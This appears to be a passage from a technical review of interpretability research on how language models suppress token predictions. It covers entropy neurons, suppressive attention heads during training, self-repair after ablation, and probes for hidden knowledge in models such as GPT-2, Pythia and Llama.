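Gurnee and colleagues also found a neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 Medium that barely affects any token's logit. Its effects varied less across the vocabulary than those of any other neuron in the model, yet its weights were the fifteenth largest. Training penalises large weights, so a neuron that did nothing should have shrunk. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explained how such "entropy neurons" work.

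They act through the final LayerNorm, which centres the residual stream and divides it by its standard deviation before the unembedding reads it. In slightly simplified notation:

logits = W_U · (x + a·w) / s

Here x is everything else in the stream, a is the neuron's activation, w is its output vector, and s is the standard deviation of x + a·w. An entropy neuron's w points in a direction that the unembedding almost ignores, so W_U · w is close to zero and the neuron adds almost nothing to any logit. But it still makes the stream larger. If w and x are uncorrelated, with standard deviations s_w and s_x, then

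s = √(s_x² + a²·s_w²)

As the activation grows, s grows, and every logit shrinks by the same factor. To double s, the neuron has to add a vector about 1.7 times as large as the rest of the stream. Logits of 5, 4 and 3 then become 2.5, 2 and 1.5, and the probabilities change from about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. The model is less confident in its top token, but the ranking of the tokens stays the same.

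GPT-2 Small's unembedding expands 768 dimensions into more than 50,000 logits, so it is surprising that it barely amplifies some directions. Stolfo and colleagues used singular value decomposition to rank directions in the residual stream by how strongly the unembedding amplifies them. The amplification falls to almost zero for about the last dozen of the 768 directions, and the entropy neurons write almost entirely to those.

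To test the mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues replaced a neuron's activation with its average and measured how much the model's loss changed. They then repeated this with the LayerNorm divisor fixed at its original value. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two results did not differ significantly. For six entropy neurons, fixing the divisor removed much of the effect, and most of it in some cases. Direct logit attribution usually fixes this divisor too, so it makes entropy neurons look unimportant. The team found entropy neurons in GPT-2, Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2.

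In ordinary text, one of the strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small slightly raises the loss when the model is right and prevents very large losses when it is confidently wrong. In one web text, for example, the model wrongly predicted "otherapy" after "Mes", and the neuron became active and reduced the loss. The neuron also responds to repetition. When the researchers repeated a 100-token passage and capped the neuron's activation at its average from the first pass, the entropy of the model's predictions fell by up to 70%. Switching off three induction heads, which predict that repeated text will continue as before, brought the neuron's activation close to its level before the repetition.

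Wang and colleagues suspected this kind of hedging in GPT-2 Small's negative heads, but those heads work differently. A negative head such as L10H7 lowers the logits of particular words and can change which one ranks first. An entropy neuron shrinks all the differences between logits together, so it can't hide an answer from a test that uses only the model's first choice, though it can affect one that samples answers or requires a minimum probability. In the example, the first token's probability fell from 0.67 to 0.51, while the third token's doubled.

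An entropy neuron can also mislead an analyst who looks for suppression by tracking the right answer's logit. In the example, that logit falls from 5 to 2.5. Subtracting the average over the vocabulary doesn't help, because the answer's lead over the average also halves, from 1 to 0.5. The analyst has to check whether the answer's logit fell relative to particular tokens or whether all the gaps between logits shrank in proportion.

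Stolfo and colleagues describe another group, token frequency neurons, which do affect some tokens more than others. They raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency in the training data. One such neuron in Pythia 410M lowers the logits of common tokens and raises those of rare ones. This could change which token ranks first, depending on how common the tokens are, not on whether they are correct.

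### How suppression develops during training

The surveys describe fully trained models. Dahiya and Blondin tested versions of Pythia saved throughout training on the names task, in which "John gave a drink to" should end with "Mary". They measured how often the model gave the right name a higher logit than the repeated one. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5, but the 160-million-parameter model scored only 0.317 after 2,000 of 143,000 training steps. The lowest accuracy was 0.293 for the 410-million model and 0.363 for the 1-billion model. All three later reached nearly 1.

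The smallest model improved at predicting text in general during this period, with its loss on ordinary text falling from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000. The accuracy also measures only which of two names the model favors. When accuracy was lowest, the model gave "John" an average probability of 0.024 and "Mary" 0.012, and its top prediction was neither name on 98.67% of prompts.

Dahiya and Blondin traced the wrong preference to heads that copy the repeated name. They first replaced the output of each of the 144 heads in the released 160-million-parameter model on one set of prompts. They kept the 21 heads whose replacement raised both the right name's probability and its lead over the repeated name and an unrelated third name. They then tested the same 21 heads on new names and sentence patterns, replacing each head's output at the last token with its average over separate prompts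 in which no name was repeated. They used an average because an output from a single prompt would have carried a particular name, which might have raised the score merely by giving "John" a new competitor.

The replacement improved the logit difference between the right and the repeated name by 0.80 in the 160-million model, 0.29 in the 410-million model and 0.38 in the 1-billion model. In a further test on the 160-million model, the selected heads had a much larger effect than is typical of their layers. They improved the difference by 1.09, while none of 200 sets of similar heads improved it by more than 0.06. The selected heads stood out less in a separately trained model of the same size, where they improved the difference by 0.319 and the best comparison set improved it by 0.316.

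These results show that the heads did harm, but not that they copied the name. To test that, the researchers replaced only the information that the heads read at the first mention of "John" with information from a different name. In the released 160-million-parameter model, the logit of "John" fell by 2.03 and the logit of the substituted name rose by 2.26, so the heads were passing on whichever name they read.

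The head that suppresses the repeated name became active later. Dahiya and Blondin found it in the fully trained model, where replacing it weakened the preference for the right name more than replacing any other head, and then traced it back through training. At the low point in the 160-million-parameter model, the head gave less than 1% of its attention to the second "John" and barely changed that name's logit. Its attention to "John" rose to 85% a thousand steps later and was 93% by the end of training, when its output pointed strongly away from "John".

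To find out whether this head's development could explain the recovery, they copied its fully trained query, key, value and output weights into the same head at the low point. They left the rest of the early model unchanged, so the head had to work with the early model's own internal states. The preference reversed at all three sizes:

| Pythia model | Logit difference at the low point | With the mature head | Fully trained | Share of the total improvement recovered |
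|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | −0.75 | +0.85 | +3.79 | 35.3% |
| 410M | −0.70 | +1.88 | +3.09 | 67.9% |
| 1B | −0.54 | +0.98 | +3.23 | 40.5% |

Copying the mature weights of eight randomly chosen heads recovered at most 10.7%. Making the early head's output 16 times larger did not reverse the preference either, so training had changed what the head computes as well as how strongly it acts. This head is also only part of the mature mechanism. In the 410-million-parameter model, adding eight heads that promote the right name raised the share recovered to 88.1%. In the fully trained 160-million-parameter model, accuracy was still 0.78 after the suppressing head was replaced.

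At the low point, the right name lost because the model couldn't yet suppress a competing name that scored higher, not because the right name was itself suppressed. The early model already had enough information to prefer "Mary" on most prompts, since changing the weights of a single head was enough to make it do so. Here the model did worse without suppression, which is the opposite of the concern that suppression hides correct answers.

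The dip recurred in all nine further training runs of the 160-million-parameter model, which varied the random seed, the order of the data or the initial weights. Accuracy fell below chance in every run, and the lowest accuracy averaged 27.7%. The evidence for the mechanism is narrower. In two GPT-2 models trained at Stanford, replacing the head that later became suppressing (a different head in each model) had almost no effect at step 1,500, but by the end of training it lowered the logit difference by 1.93 in one model and 1.51 in the other. In OLMo-1B, an open model from another family, the researchers tested only the internal state at the second mention of the repeated name. Replacing it raised the logit difference by 0.045 early in training and lowered it by 5.14 at the end.

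This order fits the copying explanation for why suppressing heads form. But Dahiya and Blondin didn't change the training data or interfere with the copying heads during training, so they can't rule out that the data alone determines the order.

### Limits of counting by weights

A suppression neuron lowers the logits of its tokens only when it is active, and counting such neurons doesn't show when that happens. Llama and many other recent models use gated MLPs, in which a neuron's activation can also be strongly negative. A neuron whose output vector looks suppressive then raises the logits of the same tokens, so the output vector alone doesn't determine the direction of the effect.

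A count can also miss suppression that doesn't act directly on the vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that reduce the output of attention heads by making them attend to the first token, from which most heads get little information. One neuron in layer 4 of GPT-2 Medium does this to a head in layer 5. If that head were carrying the right answer, the neuron would be blocking it, but the neuron's direct effect on the logits wouldn't show this. Suppressing heads aren't always near the output either. Dahiya and Blondin found one at layer 12 of 24 in Pythia 410M.

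Suppression neurons are concentrated in late layers, but the tokens they lower could be wrong answers, implausible continuations or right answers that other neurons support more strongly, so their location alone doesn't show that models suppress knowledge there. Only measurements on particular prompts can distinguish these cases, and the results differ between models. In the character-counting study *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, the last two layers of Qwen2.5-3B strongly suppressed the right count. Besides the final MLP, the second-to-last MLP accounted for about 4% of probability mass and the final attention heads for 9%. In LLaMA3.2-3B, which is similar in size, the second-to-last MLP had a negligible effect on the same task and the final attention heads accounted for only about 0.2%.

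## What changes when suppressive parts are removed

A component's weights and location don't show whether it suppresses the right answer on a particular prompt, but ablating it can test this. In several experiments, removing components improved the model's answers, though those components were not always suppressing the right answer.

### Wrong examples in the prompt

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (*Overthinking the Truth*, 2023) studied how language models respond to prompts full of mislabeled examples. They tested 11 models with 410 million to 20 billion parameters on 14 text classification datasets, for tasks such as judging the sentiment of a sentence or the topic of a news story. Each prompt contained up to 40 examples. In the main experiment they swapped the labels consistently, so in a toy version of the task every vegetable might be labeled "sport".

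GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, was 28 percentage points less accurate after 40 wrongly labeled examples than after 40 correctly labeled ones. Its errors partly followed the swapped pattern, since on tasks with more than two labels it gave the label implied by that pattern about twice as often after 40 wrongly labeled examples as it did with none.

Read with the logit lens, GPT-J's intermediate predictions were about equally accurate with right and wrong examples up to layer 13, and they diverged at the next layer on all but two datasets. With wrong examples, the prediction after 16 of the model's 28 layers was more accurate than its final answer on all but one dataset. Halawi and colleagues call this "overthinking".

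They then set the outputs of late attention heads, late MLPs or both to zero. The table gives average accuracy in percent:

| Model | Wrong examples, nothing removed | Late heads removed | Late MLPs removed | Both removed | Right examples, nothing removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 37.4 | 47.6 | 38.0 | 47.7 | 65.5 |
| GPT2-XL | 42.0 | 46.1 | 42.9 | 44.6 | 54.2 |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2 | 44.4 | 44.8 | 46.1 | 61.7 |

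In GPT-J, removing the late heads recovered a little over a third of the accuracy lost to the wrong examples, and removing the MLPs as well added almost nothing. In GPT-NeoX, removing the heads didn't help, and the gain from removing whole layers was smaller than its standard error.

Much of the effect in GPT-J came from a few heads. Halawi and colleagues looked for heads that attend to the labels of earlier examples from the same class as the current item, and selected the top five using only the toy dataset. Zeroing these five heads, about 1% of the total, closed an average of 38.9% of the accuracy gap between prompts with wrong examples and prompts with right ones across the 14 datasets. It reduced accuracy only slightly when the examples were right, and zeroing five random heads barely narrowed the gap.

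These heads copy false labels. On the toy dataset, they raised the wrong label's logit by an average of 6.5 more than the right label's. This fits the "outscored" explanation, in which the right answer is missing because a rival overtakes it. The heads might also lower the right label's logit somewhat, but the experiment doesn't show that they do, because the figure is only the difference between the two logits. Removing late components can therefore restore a right answer that nothing was suppressing.

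### Heads that oppose the right answer

In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (Wang, 2026), the heads do lower the right answer relative to the wrong one. The study used Pythia models with 410 million, 1 billion and 1.4 billion parameters. Each model saw four examples of a hidden rule and had to apply it to a new pair of digits. In the prompt "3,5,A 1,2,B 4,5,A 2,3,B 6,3," for example, the rule gives A if the digits add up to more than 7, so the right answer is A. The rules were either "hierarchical," comparing the digits with a threshold or with each other, or "modular," depending on whether the digits' sum is divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7.

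Wang assigned roles to heads in two steps and then tested the roles on new prompts:

1. **Screening.** Direct logit attribution identified heads whose support for the right label depended on the labels in the examples. Wang added the heads with the largest contributions of either sign, which gave 20 to 30 candidates for each model and rule family.
2. **Assigning roles.** Wang paired prompts that ended in the same digits but followed different rules. Changing the rule shifts the model's preference between A and B, and an intervention on one head's direct contribution shows what share of that shift the head accounts for. A head that moves the preference in the right direction by at least 5% of the shift is a "writer". A head that moves it at least 5% in the wrong direction is a "canceller".
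3. **Testing.** Wang kept these roles fixed and removed each group of heads on 500 new prompts.

The six combinations of model and rule family had 54 writer roles and 27 canceller roles in total. Setting the cancellers' outputs to zero improved accuracy in all six, by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. The logit difference between the right and wrong label rose by 0.13 to 0.29. In the best case, accuracy rose from 54.6% to 61.4%, or 34 more right answers out of 500.

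The gains are less secure than their consistency suggests. Wang repeated the test by replacing each head's output with its average over the task, which disturbs the network less than zero does:

| Rules and model | Nothing removed | Cancellers set to zero | Cancellers averaged | Writers set to zero | Writers averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical, 410M | 54.6 | 61.4 | 62.0 | 49.4 | 49.2 |
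| Hierarchical, 1B | 57.6 | 60.0 | 61.8 | 41.6 | 43.0 |
| Hierarchical, 1.4B | 60.8 | 65.4 | 62.8 | 53.6 | 56.2 |
| Modular, 410M | 55.6 | 59.0 | 58.4 | 54.8 | 59.6 |
| Modular, 1B | 54.6 | 58.2 | 56.4 | 31.2 | 63.4 |
| Modular, 1.4B | 56.2 | 59.8 | 56.0 | 55.6 | 63.0 |

On the modular rules, averaging out the writers, which are supposed to support the right answer, improved accuracy more than averaging out the cancellers did. In the 1-billion-parameter model, removing the same writers lowered accuracy to 31.2% or raised it to 63.4%, depending on what replaced them.

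A shift towards one label could produce changes like these. If every pair of digits and every rule is equally likely, a model that always answers as if the rule's condition were not met is right on about 61% of the hierarchical prompts and 71% of the modular ones. None of the intact models did better than that. An ablation could therefore improve accuracy by making the model favour one label, without improving its use of the rule. This objection applies less to the role assignments, because a head that always favours the same label would contribute equally under both rules and would receive neither role.

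The cancellers' effect also depends on the content at the positions they attend to. Wang kept the attention weights of the strongest canceller in each setting fixed and shuffled this content, which removed 52% to 83% of the head's negative contribution. In the 410-million-parameter model, this head is L11H4, and almost all of its negative contribution comes from the labels in the examples. This resembles copy suppression, which also makes words that appear in the prompt less likely, but Wang didn't test whether a prediction of the label triggers the head.

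The same heads can have the opposite effect on another task. Wang took the heads that acted as cancellers on the hierarchical rules in the 410-million-parameter model and tested them on prompts that asked for antonyms. Removing them lowered the right answer's logit by 1.56, so they had been supporting it. On prompts that asked for a country's capital, removing the group raised the right answer's logit again. L11H4 on its own slightly supported the right antonym and had almost no effect on capitals. "Canceller" therefore describes what a head does on one task, and researchers can't assume that the head suppresses right answers on others.

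The cancellers are also not in the last layers, where suppression neurons are most common. Wang describes them as clustering in early to middle layers, although none of those listed is before layer 8. In the two models with 24 layers, the deepest canceller is in layer 19, while writers extend to layers 21 to 23. In 23 of the 27 cases, there is a writer in an earlier layer than the canceller. Cancellers can evidently suppress a right answer well before the output, so an analyst who examines only the final layers could miss the suppression.

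### Facts against context

Removing a suppressive head can also make answers worse. Researchers have found this with prompts that contradict a fact the model has learned, such as "Redefine: The official language of Australia is Indonesian. The official language of Australia is". The model can complete this by copying "Indonesian" from the prompt or by recalling "English". Some attention heads favour the copied word, and others favour the true one. In GPT-2 Small, the heads that most favour the true word are L10H7 and L11H10, the two negative heads from the names task.

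Ortu and colleagues, who built the test, proposed that such heads help by suppressing copying of the false statement. The work on copy suppression suggested a simpler explanation, that the heads suppress copied words whether they are true or false. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared the two explanations in GPT-2 Small and the 6.9-billion-parameter version of Pythia.

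The researchers first repeated the original experiment, which multiplies the selected heads' attention to the false word by a chosen factor. On 10,000 prompts, the unmodified GPT-2 Small gave the true answer 412 times. It did so 65 times when they set the attention to zero, 5,032 times when they multiplied it by 5, and 5,274 times when they multiplied it by 10. When they multiplied it by 100, the model gave the true answer only 70 times and mostly produced neither the true nor the false answer.

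Campregher and colleagues replaced the false statement in each prompt with the true one. If the heads suppressed only false statements, strengthening them should now make little difference. If they suppressed copying in general, strengthening them should make the true answer less common, and it did. With attention multiplied by 10, each model gave the true answer less than 70% of the time, even though the prompt had just stated it. Pythia often answered "the" or "also" instead.

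So these heads favour the truth only when the copied word is false, and otherwise work against it. Campregher and colleagues also found that many of the recovered answers in GPT-2 Small may not have come from the model's memory. In 62.3% of its prompts, the true answer was part of the subject's name, as "Fiat" is in "Fiat Punto". With attention multiplied by 10, the model gave the true answer on 71% of these prompts but only 23% of the others, so suppressing one copied word may often have allowed the model to copy another from the subject's name.

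Pythia seems to rely more on recall. On prompts whose subject didn't contain the answer, strengthening the heads raised the share of true answers from about 30% to about 40%.

### Self-repair

Suppression also distorts what an ablation measures. For example, suppose that one head, a copier, adds 3 to the logit of a word, and a later head, a suppressor, responds to that prediction by taking off 1. Together they raise the logit by 2. If a researcher removes the copier, the suppressor no longer has a prediction to suppress and its contribution falls to zero. The measured loss is 2, although the copier had been adding 3. In Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, the definition of self-repair is:

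self-repair = change in the logit − change in the removed component's direct effect

In the example, this is −2 − (−3) = 1. The ablation makes the copier look a third less important than it was, even though no other component has taken over its function.

McDougall and colleagues measured self-repair in the names task by removing the three name mover heads and comparing every later head's contribution to the logit difference before and after. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of the self-repair because they had less to suppress.

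Much of the rest came from backup heads, which have little negative effect in the intact model but start copying the right name when the name movers are removed. When the name movers predict "Mary", the negative heads attend to "Mary" more and the backup heads attend to it less. Removing the name movers therefore weakens the suppression and strengthens the backup copying.

The combined effect can hide almost everything a component does. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that removing the three name movers changed a logit difference of 2.57 by only 0.28. The paper attributes this to eight backup heads, though McDougall's 39% figure implies that weaker suppression also contributed. Removing the name movers and backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

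A backup head that does nothing in the intact model looks the same as an irrelevant one, so ablating heads one at a time can't find it. Gong and colleagues measure each head's effect with and without the name movers, then rank the heads by how much the effect grows when the name movers are removed. A known backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. The method needs a known set of components to remove first, so it can't by itself show where a behaviour comes from.

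In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in a much larger model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla. They used 1,209 factual prompts that the model can answer correctly. One attention layer at a time, they replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts and measured the change in the logit of the model's top answer. When they replaced a middle layer's output this way, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit.

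Part of the repair came from later attention layers, which contributed more after the removal, and the rest came from late MLPs, which suppressed the top answer less than they had in the intact model. The MLPs' share of the repair grew with depth, and at layer 23 of 32 they accounted for almost all of it. This is good evidence that late MLPs in a large model routinely suppress answers the model is about to give. The model answers these prompts correctly, so such suppression need not conceal the answer.

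Rushing and Nanda extended the measurement from selected factual prompts to ordinary text and from whole layers to single heads, in models including GPT-2, Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Llama. They found self-repair for many late heads, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes it more than made up for the loss of a head that had been supporting the right word, so the model did better without that head.

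A small number of neurons did much of the repair. In the Llama model, a single neuron in the last layer made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. In a Pythia model examined more closely, such neurons usually lowered the right word's score when the model was intact and lowered it less when the head was removed. Different neurons did this on different prompts, and no neuron in the Pythia model was among the ten with the strongest repair effect on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

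#### Is the opposition already there?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that a network's later components do the same thing before and after an ablation, although the term "self-repair" suggests that the network detects damage and responds to it. They studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters as they judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two "core" neurons carried slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict.

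Instead of deleting a core neuron, the researchers varied its signal along a scale, λ. At λ = 1 the neuron has its normal value for the statement, and at λ = −1 it has the value from a matching statement with the opposite truth value. Zero is halfway between. At each point they measured how much a later component contributed to the right verdict. Within this range, most of the components followed a straight line:

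contribution = own + γ · λ

Here "own" is the component's baseline, and γ measures how strongly the component responds to the core neuron. For example, if own is 1 and γ is −2, the component contributes −1 in the intact model, +1 when λ is zero and +3 when the core signal is reversed. Ahmad and colleagues call a component with a negative γ a counterweight. Of the 81 components they tested, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted to three points predicted the measurements between those points fairly well.

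On this account, the ablation only reveals an opposition that already existed, as with the copier and the suppressor. The equation can also describe a backup head. If own is 1 and γ is −1, the head contributes nothing in the intact model but becomes active as the core signal fades. A head that seems dormant can therefore be responding to the core signal the whole time.

The evidence covers only one type of question and components that the researchers chose because their weights pointed to words about truth or falsity, so it doesn't show that counterweights are this common elsewhere. However, in GPT-2 Small's names task, seven of the ten heads that the researchers could test followed the same law, and all seven were counterweights.

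The study also identifies a problem with ordinary ablations. Setting a core neuron to zero or to its average puts it at a different λ for each pair of statements. If the two values in a pair are close, a small change can push the signal far beyond its normal range. An experimenter who meant to delete a signal may instead reverse it, so that a counterweight that used to oppose the right verdict supports it.

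Opposition of this kind may be common in ordinary runs. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that in five of seven model families, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had written. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' outputs was about −0.2, where −1 would mean exact opposites. The effect developed during training and was strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers. The paper didn't find it in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models. The measure compares whole vectors, not the scores of particular answers, so the reversed content need not be a right answer or any answer at all.

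### Opposed parts that cancel out

An analyst can also miss suppression by removing too much at once. With the hierarchical rules in Pythia-410M, setting the writers to zero lowered the average logit difference by 0.25, and setting the cancellers to zero raised it by 0.29. Setting both groups to zero, 14 heads in total, changed it by 0.00. A researcher who ran only this last test would have concluded that the heads had no effect on the answer.

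The effects cancel exactly when the heads' outputs are set to zero, but when Wang replaced them with their averages, the combined effect was −0.17. Even with zeros, accuracy rose from 54.6% to 57.6%. This is possible because an average effect of zero can include improvements on some prompts and declines on others.

Averaging over prompts can also hide opposing effects within a single head. Campregher and colleagues found that head L24H5 in Pythia-6.9B favours the false word when the answer is a place and the true word when it is a language. Over the whole dataset, its average effect on the difference between the two words' logits was 0.03, but the standard deviation was 0.78.

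Ranking heads by the size of their effect doesn't solve the problem either. Wang selected the 20 heads with the largest absolute effects in each setting. With the hierarchical rules, these included 9 of the 14 cancellers but only 1 of the 27 writers. With the modular rules, they included 16 of the 27 writers but only 1 of the 13 cancellers.

The choice of score can reverse the apparent direction of an effect. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) used 12 models to compare two measures of a removal's effect on an answer: the drop in the answer's raw logit and the change in its margin over alternatives. The two measures gave opposite results on whether the removal helped or harmed the answer in up to 45% of cases in GPT-2 Small and up to 17% in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

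### Revealed or created

Even a clear improvement after removing a suppressive part has two possible explanations. The right answer may already have been present in the intact model but suppressed, or the removal may have changed the computation and created a preference for the right answer that the intact model never had.

Removing a head can raise a word's logit solely through its effect on the final LayerNorm. The removal usually makes the residual stream smaller, and the LayerNorm divisor shrinks with it. Suppose a word has a logit of 5, of which one head contributes 0.5. Removing the head leaves 4.5. If the divisor also shrinks enough to multiply everything by 1.2, the logit becomes 5.4, so the head appears to have been suppressing the word when it was actually raising its logit.

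When Rushing and Nanda set the output of a last-layer head in Pythia-160M to zero, the correct word's logit rose on some tokens even though the head had been supporting it. Only LayerNorm's rescaling could have caused the increase, because no other component comes after this head. They roughly estimate that LayerNorm makes up for 30% of a head's direct effect on average. Ahmad and colleagues found that LayerNorm explained at most 4.5% of the response in their experiments, which changed a neuron's value instead of deleting a head.

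As with entropy neurons, rescaling alone can't change the order of the answers. If the top answer changes, something else caused it, but that cause may still be a side effect of the ablation. An ablation can give later layers a combination of inputs that no text would produce and that they weren't trained to handle. Rushing and Nanda recommend replacing the removed activations with values other than zero or holding the LayerNorm divisor fixed.

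Improved accuracy is especially hard to interpret on a test with few possible answers. A model that follows examples with wrong labels on a two-label task can score below 50%. Any damage that makes the model ignore the examples and guess will then raise its score to about 50% without revealing any knowledge.

Halawi and colleagues have some evidence against this. On a sentiment task with wrong examples, the intermediate layers' predictions were better than chance when the labels were "Positive" and "Negative", but not when they were "A" and "B", so knowledge of what the words mean contributed to the result. The intermediate state also came from an ordinary run, so it favored the right label without any intervention. The evidence from their head removals is weaker, because removing heads gives the late MLPs a state they would not normally receive.

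Wang reports no comparable measurement from an undisturbed state. The cancellers do work against the right label, but the increase in right answers after their removal could come from weaker suppression, a shift towards one label, or both. Telling these apart would take further controls, such as removing other heads to disturb the network by the same amount.

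## Whether internal states encode more than models say

Ablation changes the network, so a right answer that appears afterwards may not have been present before. A probe avoids this because it only reads the internal states of an ordinary run. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) used probes to test for hidden knowledge in three models and found it in all three. Later studies show that much of what probes detect is also available from the model's output, from the question or from a different model. A smaller part seems specific to the model's own internal states.

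### Scoring knowledge by ranking answers

A single wrong answer is a poor measure of knowledge, because the answer can change with the wording of the question or the way the model picks its tokens. Gekhman and colleagues therefore measure how well a model ranks the plausible answers to a question. They pair every right answer with every wrong one, give each answer a score, and calculate

K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs

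If K is 1, every right answer outranks every wrong one. The same model can have several values of K for one question, depending on where the scores come from. Hidden knowledge means that scoring answers from the model's internal states gives a significantly higher average K than its best output score does.

Gekhman and colleagues used three output scores. The first is the probability the model gives to the answer's tokens after the question, and the second adjusts this probability for the answer's length. The third, called P(True), is the probability the model gives to the token "True" when asked whether a proposed answer is correct. Their internal score comes from a linear probe applied to the model's state after it has processed the question and then the proposed answer.

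They give a real example from Gemma 2 9B, a Google model with 9 billion parameters. The question was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. There were two right answers and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs:

| Answer | Right? | Probability | Adjusted for length | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
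| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | 0.041 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | **3/8** | **2/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

When the answers are ranked by plain probability, "Volvo" outranks three of the four wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" outranks none, so K is 3/8. The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly, so its K is 1. But K measures only whether the order is right. The probe gives all six answers, even "Volvo Buses", scores below 0.5, so it would reject them all if that were the threshold for accepting an answer.

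### Right answers that never appear

In the full experiment, Gekhman and colleagues asked versions of Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2 with 7 to 9 billion parameters roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question, graded them with another language model, and added the reference answer if it was missing. They trained the probe on separate questions, mostly ones the model could answer, so that the probe would learn to distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question.

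The probe had a higher average K than every output score in all 12 combinations of model and question type. Its average advantage over the best output score, which was always P(True), was 40% in relative terms. This advantage ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. Llama's gap would have been considerably larger without P(True).

All 1,000 sampled answers were wrong on 56% of the questions. On 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong candidate, even though the model had never produced the reference answer. Gekhman and colleagues got 7.2% when they counted only questions where no sample was right and the reference answer had a probability below 1%.

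That 7.2% is about one in eight of the questions on which every sample was wrong, so luck may explain some of these cases. The Volvo question had four wrong answers, so a random ranking would put the right answer first one time in five. With 100 wrong answers, the chance would be about one in 100. The result is therefore stronger for questions on which the model gave many different wrong answers.

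A higher K also doesn't lead directly to better answers. The models' usual answers were right 21.2% of the time on average. Choosing the sample the probe scored highest out of 1,000 raised this to 23.7%, while choosing the most probable sample raised it to 22.3%. Gemma had the largest gap in K but improved the least, from 22.7% to 23.7%. Adding the missing reference answers to the candidates raised the average to 32.0%, so the main obstacle was often that the samples didn't include the right answer.

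Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, found a similar problem without using a probe. They gave 16 models only the first token of the right answer and let them continue. On English questions whose answers had at least two tokens, this cue corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors, while a random first token lowered accuracy. The cue corrected about two-thirds of the errors when the right first token had ranked second to fifth in the model's predictions, but fewer than a third when it had ranked lower than 1,000th.

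The first token reveals part of the answer, so these corrections could come partly from the hint. Sok and colleagues therefore compared correct openings with incorrect ones of the same type and prior probability. The models continued the correct ones more confidently, which suggests that they can recognise the start of an answer they fail to produce.

### Predicting errors from internal states

Many probing studies attempt the easier task of predicting whether a model's answer is right. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, found that internal states contain a good deal of information about this, concentrated at particular tokens. They also found cases where a model encoded the right answer but gave a wrong one. Their probes worked across similar tasks but failed on very different ones, so they concluded that models have several separate representations of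 truthfulness.

As Gekhman and colleagues point out, knowing that an answer is wrong doesn't require knowing the right one. A probe can predict errors well just by recognising hard questions. Suppose half the questions in a test are about famous people and half about obscure ones, and a model correctly answers 80% of the first half and 20% of the second. A probe that detects only fame will then predict success or failure with 80% accuracy.

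In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's internal states contain private information about whether it will succeed on a question. They recorded the states of Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, all with 7 to 9 billion parameters, at the end of each question, before the model answered. One probe predicted a model's success from its own state, and others predicted it from a different model's state on the same question. If the model has private information, the first probe should do better.

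Ashuach and colleagues found that, on the full test sets, probes of a model's own states mostly predicted whether it would answer correctly no better than the best alternative did. They measured the probes by AUC, the chance that a question the model gets right receives a higher score than one it gets wrong, where 0.5 is guessing. On three sets of factual questions, the AUC for Llama's and Qwen's own states was between 0.012 lower and 0.002 higher than for the best alternative. Gemma's own states had an advantage of about 0.02, but they were usually the best for predicting the other models' success too, so they may simply contain more information about the questions. On mathematics problems, no model's own states had a reliable advantage.

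The comparison has a weakness because the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions, so a probe that predicts one model's success can also predict the other's fairly well. Ashuach and colleagues therefore ran a second comparison using only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On these, a model's own states predicted its success better than the other model's states did in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset, by 0.015 to 0.034. This advantage was close to zero in early layers, became reliable from about layer 10 to 15, and grew towards the output. There was no such advantage in mathematics.

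Ashuach and colleagues repeated the test on a larger model, Qwen-3-32B, and found a significant advantage on two of the three factual datasets. Models therefore seem to have a little private information about whether they will recall a fact. In the main experiment, this information closed only 3% to 7% of the gap between the best alternative and perfect prediction.

These results limit what error detection can show, but they don't explain Gekhman's finding. All the candidates in the ranking test answer the same question, so a probe can't rank them by how hard the question is.

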